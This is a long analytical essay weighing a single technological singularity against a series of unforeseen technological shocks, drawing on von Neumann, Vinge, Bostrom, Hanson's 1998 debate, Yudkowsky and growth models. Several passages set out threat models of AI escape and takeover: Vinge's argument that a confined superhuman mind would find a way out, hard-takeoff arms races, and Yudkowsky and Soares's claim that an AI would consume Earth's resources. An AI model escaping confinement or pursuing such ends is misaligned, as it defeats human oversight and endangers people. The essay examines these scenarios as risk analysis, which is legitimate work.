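# A series of unforeseen technological shocks or a single singularity: which is the greater catastrophic risk?

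## Two pictures of how technology could cause a catastrophe

Writers who fear that technology might ruin civilization disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a single event that they can already name, usually the building of machines far more intelligent than people. Others expect a series of inventions whose effects nobody foresees. Any one of these might be ruinous, or together they might wear a society down. Both views go back to the mathematician John von Neumann (1903–1957), who helped found game theory, built early electronic computers, worked on nuclear weapons and, in his last years, sat on the United States Atomic Energy Commission.

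The only evidence that John von Neumann expected a single great break is one sentence by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had known him for 25 years. In a tribute published after von Neumann's death, *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not make clear which of them chose the word. Mathematicians use "essential singularity" for a point near which a function never settles towards any value, not even infinity, so the term suits a future that cannot be extrapolated from the past. It does not imply thinking machines. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who later made "singularity" famous as a name for the arrival of superhuman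 intelligence, remarked in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

Von Neumann's own account, the essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in June 1955, traced the danger to the size of the earth. He argued that people had mostly used faster machines and communications to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. The effects of each technology therefore spread over a larger area. While there was still room to expand, the industrial revolution had a safety margin, because expansion could absorb the tensions that industrialization created. By the 1950s that margin had almost gone, and even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry might decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure.

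Von Neumann thought the crisis came from technological power itself, whose "danger is intrinsic," rather than from accidents, human error, or an especially vicious device. In his view, the techniques that threaten people are the useful ones or close relatives of them. For example, people who learn to improve the climate for farmers also learn how to wage climatic warfare.

He therefore had little faith in banning the worst technologies. Governments that tried to keep military science separate from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to enforce it would be a sign that nations had already solved the problem. The only option he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year, and he expected no permanent solution.

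Von Neumann's other reason for modesty was that people predict badly. He wrote that experience showed that even small technological changes transform politics and social life in unpredictable ways, and that most contemporary "first guesses" about them are wrong. Some of his own guesses were wrong too. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades and that large-scale intervention in the climate would probably arrive in about the same time, but neither happened. He mentioned that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, but he offered this as a sign of how readily people might learn to steer the climate, and went on to discuss ways of melting ice fields on purpose. The unintended warming has turned out to matter more than deliberate climate control. Ulam recorded another failed forecast. Von Neumann's predictions about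 the Second World War had mostly been right, but almost as soon as it ended he thought a new calamity extremely likely.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), reads the 1955 essay as an argument about technology in general, although its detailed examples are mostly nuclear weapons and climate control. That seems right, because the essay's claim about intrinsic danger doesn't depend on which technology is involved. Its remedy is weaker than its diagnosis, because a long sequence of small decisions protects people only if they survive their mistakes and can correct them. Those who expect one decisive event deny that this condition holds.

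### Catastrophes, shocks and endpoints

A *global catastrophe* is harm that devastates civilization, whether or not civilization recovers. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be one, even if the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything within two centuries. A harm can affect the whole world without being a catastrophe. *Existential Risks*, an early paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the thinning of the ozone layer as its example of a global but endurable harm.

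An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second part of the definition covers cases where people survive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Permanence is the key condition. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) observes that one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilization, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why people would not rebuild.

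Greaves treats an existential catastrophe as a type of event, which makes the term hard to apply to inventions with unforeseen effects. Suppose somebody helps a stranger across a road and, through a chain of consequences nobody could have traced, this leads to a permanent world dictatorship a century later. If an existential catastrophe is whatever brings about the loss of most of the future's value, then helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not obviously wrong. One can avoid it by requiring the causal chain to be predictable, or at least robust to small changes in how things began. Under that requirement, an invention whose ruinous effects nobody could have predicted is not a catastrophe either, though the dictatorship it leads to still is. It seems best to use the word for the outcome and treat the cause separately.

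A *technological shock* is a new technology whose effects change society faster than its institutions adjust. The printing press, for example, made copying cheap from the 1450s and helped set off the Reformation, while rulers and churches took decades to work out how to govern it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposed a similar test for artificial intelligence. If labour markets, schools and law adapt within years, society is absorbing the technology as it did earlier ones; if the technology overwhelms them within months, something new is happening. The printing press changed society slowly by that standard, but institutions also adapted slowly. A shock depends on the gap between the two speeds, so the same invention may shock one society but not another.

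A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity, is one that most of the economy comes to use and that becomes the basis for further inventions. It need not be a shock, since it may spread slowly enough for people to adjust. It may also cause several shocks, decades apart, as new uses appear.

An *endpoint* is a single event or threshold, named in advance, that people expect to determine how the future turns out. The statistician I. J. Good described the best-known one in the 1960s, in a passage that Vinge quotes. He wrote that a machine far surpassing every human intellect would be the "last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. As that condition implies, an endpoint may turn out well.

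Makrehchi argues that history contains no true singularity, only rapid changes that people eventually brought under new norms and institutions, and cites seven upheavals from the invention of writing to the internet. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because some societies may come through a shock that others do not. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of peoples, crops and diseases between the hemispheres after 1492. Makrehchi counts it as absorbed by evolving states and markets, but the Aztec and Inca states did not absorb it.

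### One event or many, foreseen or unforeseen

Arguments about technological catastrophe often conflate two questions: whether the danger comes from one event or many, and whether people can foresee it. Those who talk about a singularity tend to assume one foreseeable event, and those who talk about shocks tend to assume many unforeseeable ones, but the answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to the other. In the table, "foreseen" means somebody has described both the invention and the harm early enough for others to act.

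| | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| **One event** | Engineers build a machine far more intelligent than people and lose control of it. | A chance discovery gives any small group a cheap and simple way to do catastrophic damage, which Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin". |
| **Many events** | The spread of nuclear arms, automation and climate control together break the political order, roughly as von Neumann feared. | A run of inventions like the internet and the smartphone, each with social effects that nobody planned for, weakens institutions until they fail. |

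Foresight comes in degrees, so real positions do not always fit in one cell. Vinge named the event to watch for but thought its trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved. Von Neumann could list the coming technologies and some of their military uses, but denied that anyone could predict their political effects. A person may know which invention is coming without knowing its date or its effects, and preparing for it requires knowing at least some of those effects.

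It is also unclear how many events a singularity would involve. In the talk *The Singularity* (2004), the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling supposed for the sake of argument that some kind of singularity did arrive. Sterling suggested that different singularities would keep coming on different schedules, while the people living among them found most things banal. What looks like a single break from a distance might be a series to the people living through it. Vinge had written that without superhuman intelligence the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and Sterling thought this a great description of the world as it already was. The phrase also comes close to describing repeated technological shocks, which Vinge had mentioned only as the lesser alternative.

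Lawmakers find it easier to regulate some cells of the table than others. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that train the largest AI models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text archived by AGORA, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in "a single incident" of one of a few listed kinds. This definition fits the cell for one foreseen event. If a model helped to kill forty people in each of ten unconnected incidents, 400 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold for deaths and injuries. Developers must also report some smaller incidents, including any loss of control over a model that causes bodily injury, so officials might notice a series as it built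 up. The definition excludes dangers that nobody could foresee, however large. A legislature could probably not avoid this, since a company cannot plan against a harm that no one has described.

### What "greater risk" can mean

The greater of two risks may be the one that is more probable, the one with the worse outcome, or the one that people have less chance of preparing for. Bostrom described the seriousness of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), severity (how badly it would affect them) and probability. Bostrom used "probability" to mean the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have on present evidence. Even an empty cave is risky in this sense if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. Without a notion like this, nobody could assign a probability to an invention that no one has thought of yet.

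The less likely of two risks can be the worse one. Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing everybody, and another has a 20% chance of killing a tenth of everybody, after which civilization recovers. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the expected number of deaths is 80 million from the first danger and 160 million from the second. Counting future people reverses the order. In his most conservative estimate, Bostrom assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10¹⁴ lives, or a hundred trillion.

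The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, made the same point without the arithmetic. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much larger, because only the second ends human history. This judgement depends on a contested view about the value of people who do not yet exist. Greaves points out that it follows naturally if the goodness of a world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. It follows much less clearly on "person-affecting" theories, which hold, roughly, that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. A reader who holds such a theory may rank the recoverable danger higher without having miscalculated.

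Preparation works by lowering the probability of a disaster or its severity, so the chance of preparing is not one of Bostrom's variables. It still deserves separate treatment, because two dangers that are equally likely and equally bad may differ greatly in what people can do about them. If a singularity is identified as a danger decades ahead, researchers and governments have time to work on that particular problem, though they may get only one attempt. People cannot prepare specifically for a series of unforeseen shocks, but the survivors of each shock can learn from it if the next one leaves them time. A danger may therefore rank higher on one of these measures and lower on another, so the comparison between shocks and a singularity has to consider probability, severity and the chance of preparing separately.

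## What writers have meant by the singularity

Writers have given the word "singularity" at least nine meanings, and nobody can judge how likely a singularity is, or how bad it would be, without first choosing one. Anders Sandberg collected these meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). They range from accelerating technological growth to progress that becomes infinite at a definite date, which hardly anyone believes in. Sandberg noted that Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several of them. He also found confusion over whether the important thing is the event, its uniqueness in history or the long trend behind it.

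Only some of the nine meanings describe an endpoint. In what Sandberg calls a "complexity disaster", for instance, a society becomes more interconnected and productive but less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. People who fear a series of unforeseen shocks could accept that description with little change.

Most of the argument has been about three of these meanings. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described them as schools of thought in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group he co-founded. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim. He thought the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another.

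### Yudkowsky's three schools

The core claim of the *accelerating change* school is that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. People expect roughly as much change in future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technological advances speed up further advances, so change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

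The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known member of this school. In Sandberg's summary, Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" begins with the idea that an evolutionary process uses the most capable methods of one stage to create the next, which makes progress exponential. As the process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil holds that a new method then replaces it and exponential growth continues. This last step is the weakest, because growth stays smooth only if a replacement arrives in time, and the fact that one did so before is limited evidence that the next one will.

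Accelerating change has no natural endpoint. An exponential curve looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on it, so a forecaster who wants a singularity has to pick a threshold, as Kurzweil did when he chose 2045. Taken alone, the accelerating change school's core claim implies that new technologies will arrive at ever shorter intervals, leaving people less time to adjust to each, which is closer to a series of technological shocks than to a single break. Yudkowsky listed Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, among the school's advocates, though with a question mark.

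The second school, which Yudkowsky called the *event horizon* and others call the prediction horizon, comes from Vinge. He first wrote about the singularity in a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his list *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He took the word partly from physics. The physicist Stephen Hawking, quoted by the Long Now Foundation, said that the laws of science and the ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity inside a black hole. Vinge had a similar problem with prediction as a novelist. In an early remark quoted in Singularity Weblog's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, he complained that a story set more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between" if the world is to stay intelligible.

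This school's core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, so a future shaped by greater intelligence will differ in kind from anything people know. The strong claim is that such a future is absolutely unpredictable, since predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue will move, you must play chess as well as it does. But this example does not establish the strong claim, because a beginner who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict with great confidence that it will win, since she knows it was built to win.

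I. J. Good founded the third school, the *intelligence explosion*, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the source of his remark about the last invention. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Yudkowsky's core claim is broader and doesn't depend on such machines. For example, people who had improved their minds with brain-computer interfaces would probably use their greater intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces.

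The strong claim is that the loop runs away, as nuclear fission does in a bomb, because each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to an average of 0.9 others, the process would die out after an average of ten improvements, counting the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If the average stayed above one, the process could continue until it met a physical limit. Good's argument gives a reason to expect the loop, but it doesn't establish whether the average is above one or how long each round takes.

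Yudkowsky used a forecast for the year 2099 to show that the strong claims conflict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extended from 2007 to 2099, it gives 46 doublings, or roughly a 70-trillion-fold increase. Suppose somebody makes this forecast and also expects machines to become more intelligent than people well before 2099. The strong form of the prediction horizon implies that the forecast is worthless, because minds that no human can second-guess will be deciding what hardware to build. The strong form of the intelligence explosion implies that the forecast growth is far too slow, because a two-year doubling time reflects the pace of human engineers, and progress will run at the speed of transistors once machines do the designing.

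The prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion conflict less sharply. A forecast that the explosion will produce minds vastly beyond ours is a forecast about the world after superhuman intelligence, and under the strong version of the horizon no such forecast is possible. But a person can believe that the transition will be an intelligence explosion and that we can't predict what comes afterwards, which is roughly what Vinge believed.

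Some later writers leave out the idea of a horizon. *Against the singularity hypothesis* adopts a definition with three components: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history. If the quantity is the general intelligence of machines that improve themselves, this is Good's argument in modern form. The definition does not require the effects to be unforeseeable, so a singularity might be abrupt and still have fairly predictable effects.

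### The debate of 1998

The economist Robin Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to examine the idea properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, including Bostrom, Sandberg, Nielsen and Yudkowsky. Good was invited but did not contribute. Vinge replied to each commentator, and the argument continued for two weeks in September on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about improving humans through technology.

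Bostrom complained that "the singularity" might refer to any of three separate things: *verticality*, meaning extremely fast technological progress; *superintelligence*, the creation of minds greater than human; and *unpredictability*. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell which belonged to the definition. If progress became vertical and superintelligence arrived, but people could still predict what came next, it would be unclear whether no singularity had occurred, or one had occurred and Vinge had been partly wrong about it. Bostrom admitted that the question was purely verbal, but thought an answer would stop people talking past one another.

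Sandberg divided the meanings of "singularity" differently, in a scheme that the writer Damien Broderick summarized for the debate. In a *transcension*, people change themselves into something completely unlike humanity, for example by copying their minds into computers. At an *inflexion point*, the S-shaped curve of progress stops getting steeper and begins to level off. The *prediction horizon* is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is happening.

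| What the claim concerns | Yudkowsky (2007) | Bostrom (1998) | Sandberg (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pace of change | Accelerating change | Verticality | Inflexion point |
| Minds beyond the human | Intelligence explosion | Superintelligence | Transcension |
| The limits of foresight | Event horizon | Unpredictability | Prediction horizon |

Only the bottom row contains nearly the same idea three times. In the top row, verticality means extremely fast progress, while the inflexion point is the moment after which progress slows. Yudkowsky later dismissed the inflexion point as a definition with no argument, and asked what would follow from it. But if technological shocks come fastest around the inflexion point and further apart afterwards, a civilization that gets through the steepest stretch has passed the worst of the danger from them. The danger from an intelligence explosion does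 not ease in this way, at least until the explosion reaches physical limits.

Bostrom objected mainly to the claim that the world after the singularity is unpredictable, which he thought very strong. It means that people cannot know anything about that world, not just that they know little. Anyone convinced of this would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because they could not anticipate how their actions would affect the outcome. The objection is a good one, and it applies to fear as well as to planning. If people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, nobody could say that extinction was more likely than paradise, and the singularity could not be ranked against other dangers.

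Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would colonize space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected that people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion was that people could predict the future from the values of whoever built the superintelligence, because its makers would influence its goals and it would have the power to reshape the world to meet them. People could therefore list the few values that influential people were likely to hold at the time, and expect the world to settle into a state that satisfied one of them as fully as possible. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis". He allowed that it might be hard to calculate what such a world would contain, and harder still to imagine living in it, but thought that people might make useful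 predictions about a being whose experience they could not share.

These examples are weaker than the objection they illustrate. The prediction about space assumes that a superintelligence would want more matter and energy, and the track hypothesis assumes that its makers would succeed in giving it their values. Bostrom recognized the second assumption. He wrote that a superintelligence might have unintended values, but only through a serious mistake, and he gave turning the universe into as many park benches as possible as an example of a conceivable but pointless aim. The people who most fear superintelligence today think this kind of mistake is what would normally happen.

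Other participants attacked the comparison behind the horizon, Vinge's suggestion that superhuman beings would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans have a general ability to reason and use language, and can learn about minds unlike their own. The programmer Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict us in the respects that concern them. A butterfly does not know what a human is, but it flies away from large animals, including people trying to catch it. Avoiding large animals helps Finney's butterfly escape a net, but does not protect it when a farmer sprays the field. If the comparison holds, people might predict much about superhuman beings and still fail to foresee what kills them.

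Vinge partly conceded in his reply, admitting that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. On this view, a superhuman being might be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. It would coordinate a vast amount of information unconsciously, while the part that made the final decisions might not be much deeper than a human being. He was prepared to defend the claim that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He also wrote that if the transition was slow, speculating about what superhumans would be like was a matter of life and death. This amounts to accepting Bostrom's point, since speculation can save lives only if it has some chance of being right.

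Hanson was mostly satisfied. In *Singularity* (1998), a post to the mailing list, he concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and turned to timing. He argued that most thoughtful people would agree that if our descendants survive and improve their technology for another billion years, they may well create superhuman machines and a world we would struggle to imagine. For Hanson, Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman machines would arrive in a few decades and the transformation would follow within a few years.

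Vinge supported it with an analogy. Natural selection can test designs only in the world, whereas people can test ideas in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Computers that ran such simulations faster than brains do would bring a similar speedup. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster, and he offered two pieces of evidence against it. Economic growth had accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and computers had become much faster in the twentieth century without much increase in growth. Finney replied that computers might make little difference until they were powerful enough to do a large share of the thinking. If so, Hanson's evidence does not count against Vinge's claim, but the evidence up to 1998 could not support it either.

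Vinge's softer position didn't last, at least in his public talks. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), he said that events after the singularity are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that this made long-term thinking impractical in any future that contained a singularity.

### A predictable event with an unpredictable aftermath

In *Technological Singularity*, another version of his essay, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He was confident partly because there were several routes to it, so if one failed, another might succeed. Engineers might build superhuman computers, large networks and their users might "wake up" together, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the human brain. He also thought that competition made the event practically inevitable if it was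 possible at all, because every advance in automation brings such economic, military and even artistic advantages that a government that forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

He said people could recognize its approach by automation replacing workers in higher and higher-level jobs and by radical ideas becoming commonplace ever more quickly. In the 1998 debate he added a sign from engineering. He would bet against a singularity if programmers went on writing the largest systems as ordinary deterministic software, but he thought one was probably on its way if they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology. Today's large neural networks, which engineers train instead of programming line by line, fit the latter description fairly well.

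Vinge said he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, or even a day or two, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. He guessed that human beings might become extinct, or that they might become immortal and turn into their own successors. He also guessed that machines with roughly human minds might survive as components of greater ones, some of them so single-minded that a person like that would be put in a mental hospital today.

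Vinge's singularity is both an endpoint and a source of surprise. It resembles an invention whose effects nobody foresees, except that everyone knows where to look for early signs. A government could monitor the computer industry for them, but if what followed were as unpredictable as Vinge sometimes claimed, the government would not know how to respond.

When Vinge wrote about safety, he himself made predictions about what lay beyond the horizon, including how superhuman minds and the people who build them would behave. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. To argue that this would fail, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and over some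 years the prisoner would surely find a way out. He also argued against building strict rules into the machines, because the rules would make them less capable and competition would favour machines without them. Yet he wrote that people were free to set the initial conditions of the singularity so that events unfolded in ways "less inimical than others". That makes sense only if people can tell in advance, at least roughly, which conditions would lead to less harmful outcomes.

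A prisoner who only thinks faster has what Vinge called "weak superhumanity". The horizon depends on "strong superhumanity", a difference in the quality of thought. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. The distinction helps explain why he could be definite about escape but vague about everything afterwards. It also limits his case for unknowability, because some important predictions can still be made, including that people would lose control.

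### Which danger these writers feared most

Vinge thought worse things could happen than a singularity. In a conference talk, he called it "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario on the horizon" (Vinge, 2005), and he repeated the judgement in 2007. He was ranking it first only among futures that are not catastrophes, so he could still have thought that some catastrophe was more likely than all of those futures combined. He added that the singularity itself could be catastrophic.

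In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined a future without a singularity, an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody learns to write software that makes full use of better hardware, large projects fail more and more spectacularly, and progress in computing stalls. Nuclear weapons would still exist, and he feared another standoff like the one from 1970 to 1990, when the superpowers might have fired tens of thousands of warheads within days, perhaps without any deliberate political decision. He thought people had forgotten that period because they had become so worried about nuclear terrorism. He considered a return to such a standoff very plausible and thought that, combined with environmental stress, it could plausibly end civilization.

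He saw two main possibilities if people survived the century. One was a golden age of peace, long lives and a smaller population. The other, which he found much more plausible, was a "Wheel of Time", in which disasters repeatedly destroy civilization and the survivors rebuild it. He admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles except that the worst could probably kill everyone. Humanity has only one history to learn from, so he recommended self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth as a refuge and a source of further experience.

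Vinge thought that whether the singularity would be any better depended mainly on its speed. In a *soft takeoff* the transition takes years, and people might not even agree on when it began or ended. In a *hard takeoff* it takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. Vinge saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff. He called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing", more like an avalanche or an earthquake than a social change, and quite possibly beyond any rational planning. It might follow from an innocent experiment or come at the climax of an arms race. In 1998 he had described such a race, in which two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence will win for good, spy on each other with better and better technology until they take enormous chances in the final hours. He wrote that this might be a real extinction event.

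In the same debate, Vinge ranked possible futures from most to least likely, though he remarked that it was foolish to bet. He put a very hard takeoff, arising among great numbers of small networked devices, first. The failure of the singularity to happen at all was second, followed by gentler routes. In 2005 he still gave reasons for thinking a hard takeoff plausible or even likely. Together, his hopes and his forecasts suggest that the singularity offered the best chance of a good future but was quite likely to arrive in the form he dreaded. His practical advice was to work on amplifying human intelligence, so that researchers could keep up with events. But he took seriously a friend's objection that human minds carry millions of years of violent evolution, and that machines designed from scratch might be less destructive.

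The novelist David Brin was more emphatic about the danger of not having a singularity. In the 1998 debate he said he believed a singularity was highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept". The means of mass destruction, from atomic bombs to germ warfare, were spreading from states to groups and individuals, and Brin thought everyone was doomed unless sanity and wisdom expanded as quickly. He thought humanity would either reach a more knowledgeable society, destroy itself, or retreat into a traditional way of life that discouraged dangerous exploration.

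An awful alternative gives people a reason to hope for the singularity, but no reason to expect it. Brin's argument also relies on the singularity bringing greater wisdom and accountability to protect people, and a machine far more intelligent than people might bring neither. Vinge agreed with Brin about the threat. He called self-destruction "quite a plausible scenario" and suspected that the peaceful 1990s would prove to be a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became very widely available.

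At the time Yudkowsky was the most enthusiastic. He declared that his first allegiance was to the singularity and not to humanity, because he thought superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. He now holds almost the opposite view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, and that humanity will probably go extinct as a result. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents this as the one easy prediction in a field where most things are hard to predict. In an online supplement to the book, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI would most likely use up the Earth's resources in pursuit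 of some end of its own, and people would die as a consequence. They say the book's title does not express complete certainty, but they consider other outcomes much less likely.

This is a prediction about what lies beyond Vinge's horizon, and it has the same structure as the prediction that Deep Blue will win. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that almost anything a superintelligence might want would require resources that people need to live, but they do not claim to know what it would want or how it would act. Critics can reject that argument, but not merely on the grounds that superhuman minds are hard to predict, because extreme ignorance of a superintelligence's aims does not by itself favour the view that it would spare us.

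Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the dangers that worried Vinge and Brin. Another part of the supplement, *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, calls nuclear war and bioterrorism real threats but superintelligence "uniquely pressing". One reason they give is that investors spend enormous sums on making AI more capable, and companies pay some AI engineers millions of dollars, whereas nobody invests tens of billions of dollars in creating superviruses. This comparison supports the view that superintelligence may arrive soon, but to show that it would do more harm than an engineered virus, they need the separate argument about resources.

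The two sides also compare the singularity with different alternatives. Vinge and Brin compared it with a future in which it never comes, and they feared what people would do to one another in that future. The alternative for Yudkowsky and Soares is a future in which governments halt the work, which Penguin, the publisher of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes as the book's central demand. A world without superintelligence could be as dangerous as Vinge supposed and still be safer than a world that builds it now. Vinge would have objected that no halt could hold, because competitors would continue the work. If he was right, people can influence only how a singularity comes, and a soft takeoff is the most they can aim for.

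## Models of sudden and gradual change

Vinge thought that the outcome of a singularity depended mainly on whether the takeoff was soft or hard. Several writers have tried to work out which is more likely from mathematics, economic history and, more recently, the work of AI companies. Most of their models start from the idea that a larger and richer population invents more and its inventions make it larger and richer still, so the growth rate itself rises.

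### Growth that reaches infinity

An economy that grows by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years, however large it gets. Suppose instead that growth speeds up with size. If x is the size of the economy and t is time, the simplest equation for this is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

where a and b are positive constants. The growth rate is a·x^b, so b measures how strongly size raises it. If b were zero, growth would be exponential. Dividing both sides by x^(1+b) and integrating from a starting size x0 gives

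x^(−b) = x0^(−b) − a·b·t

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at the date

t* = 1/(a·b·x0^b)

As x^(−b) approaches zero, x grows without limit, so the economy becomes infinite at a definite date. Growth of this kind is called hyperbolic.

If the economy's present size is 1, its present growth rate is 3% and b is one half, then t* is 1/(0.03 × 0.5), or about 67 years. The economy quadruples in about 33 years, then again in about 17, 8 and 4. Each quadrupling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 67 years. At a steady 3%, every quadrupling would take about 46 years.

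No real economy can become infinite. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford pointed out in the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay that adding a simple term for resistance removes any singularity, and that some resistance always exists because nothing works perfectly. The first equation gains such a term if its right-hand side is multiplied by (1 − x/K), where K is the largest size the economy can reach. If K is 100, growth today is 2.97% instead of 3%, a difference too small to detect in economic statistics. The growth rate climbs to a peak of about 11.5% when the economy is 33 times its present size, then falls towards zero as the economy levels off at 100 times its present size.

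Benford's point rules out infinite growth, but the economy could still grow fast enough to cause upheaval. With the limit, the economy in this example grows fifty-fold in 62 years, compared with 57 years without it. Steady growth of 3% a year would make it only about six times larger in 62 years. How violent the change is depends on how high the limit is, and early data provide almost no information about that.

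World population is a real example of a limit taking effect. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of population figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, but the curve fitted well. That date has passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The physicist Victor Yakovenko re-examined the data in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025). When b is 1, as it was in von Foerster's fit, one divided by the population falls in a straight line. Yakovenko found such a line from about 1700 to 2000, heading for zero in 2030, but the points after 2000 bend away from it.

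Yakovenko expects the population to peak at about 8.2 billion in 2030. That is probably too low, since the population had already reached 8.06 billion in 2023, and United Nations demographers projected in 2024 that growth would last into the 2080s. But growth has clearly slowed. This happened because women in most of the world had fewer children as living standards rose, not because of famine or war, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier population curve.

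### Dating the explosion

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, later fitted similar curves to population and world output since the year 0 and to stock-market indices. They put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. Their simpler fits gave later dates, 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for two American share indices. They warned that many different solutions fit such noisy data almost equally well, so to narrow the range they used a more elaborate curve, with waves that come faster as the critical date approaches. The ten-year margin deserves little trust, because a curve with more adjustable parameters will fit better whether or not the waves are real.

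Johansen and Sornette took the critical date to mean an abrupt change of regime, as when a liquid freezes. Because population growth had peaked around 1970, about 80 years before their date, they thought the change might already have begun. A transition that takes 80 years is far slower than even what Vinge meant by a soft takeoff.

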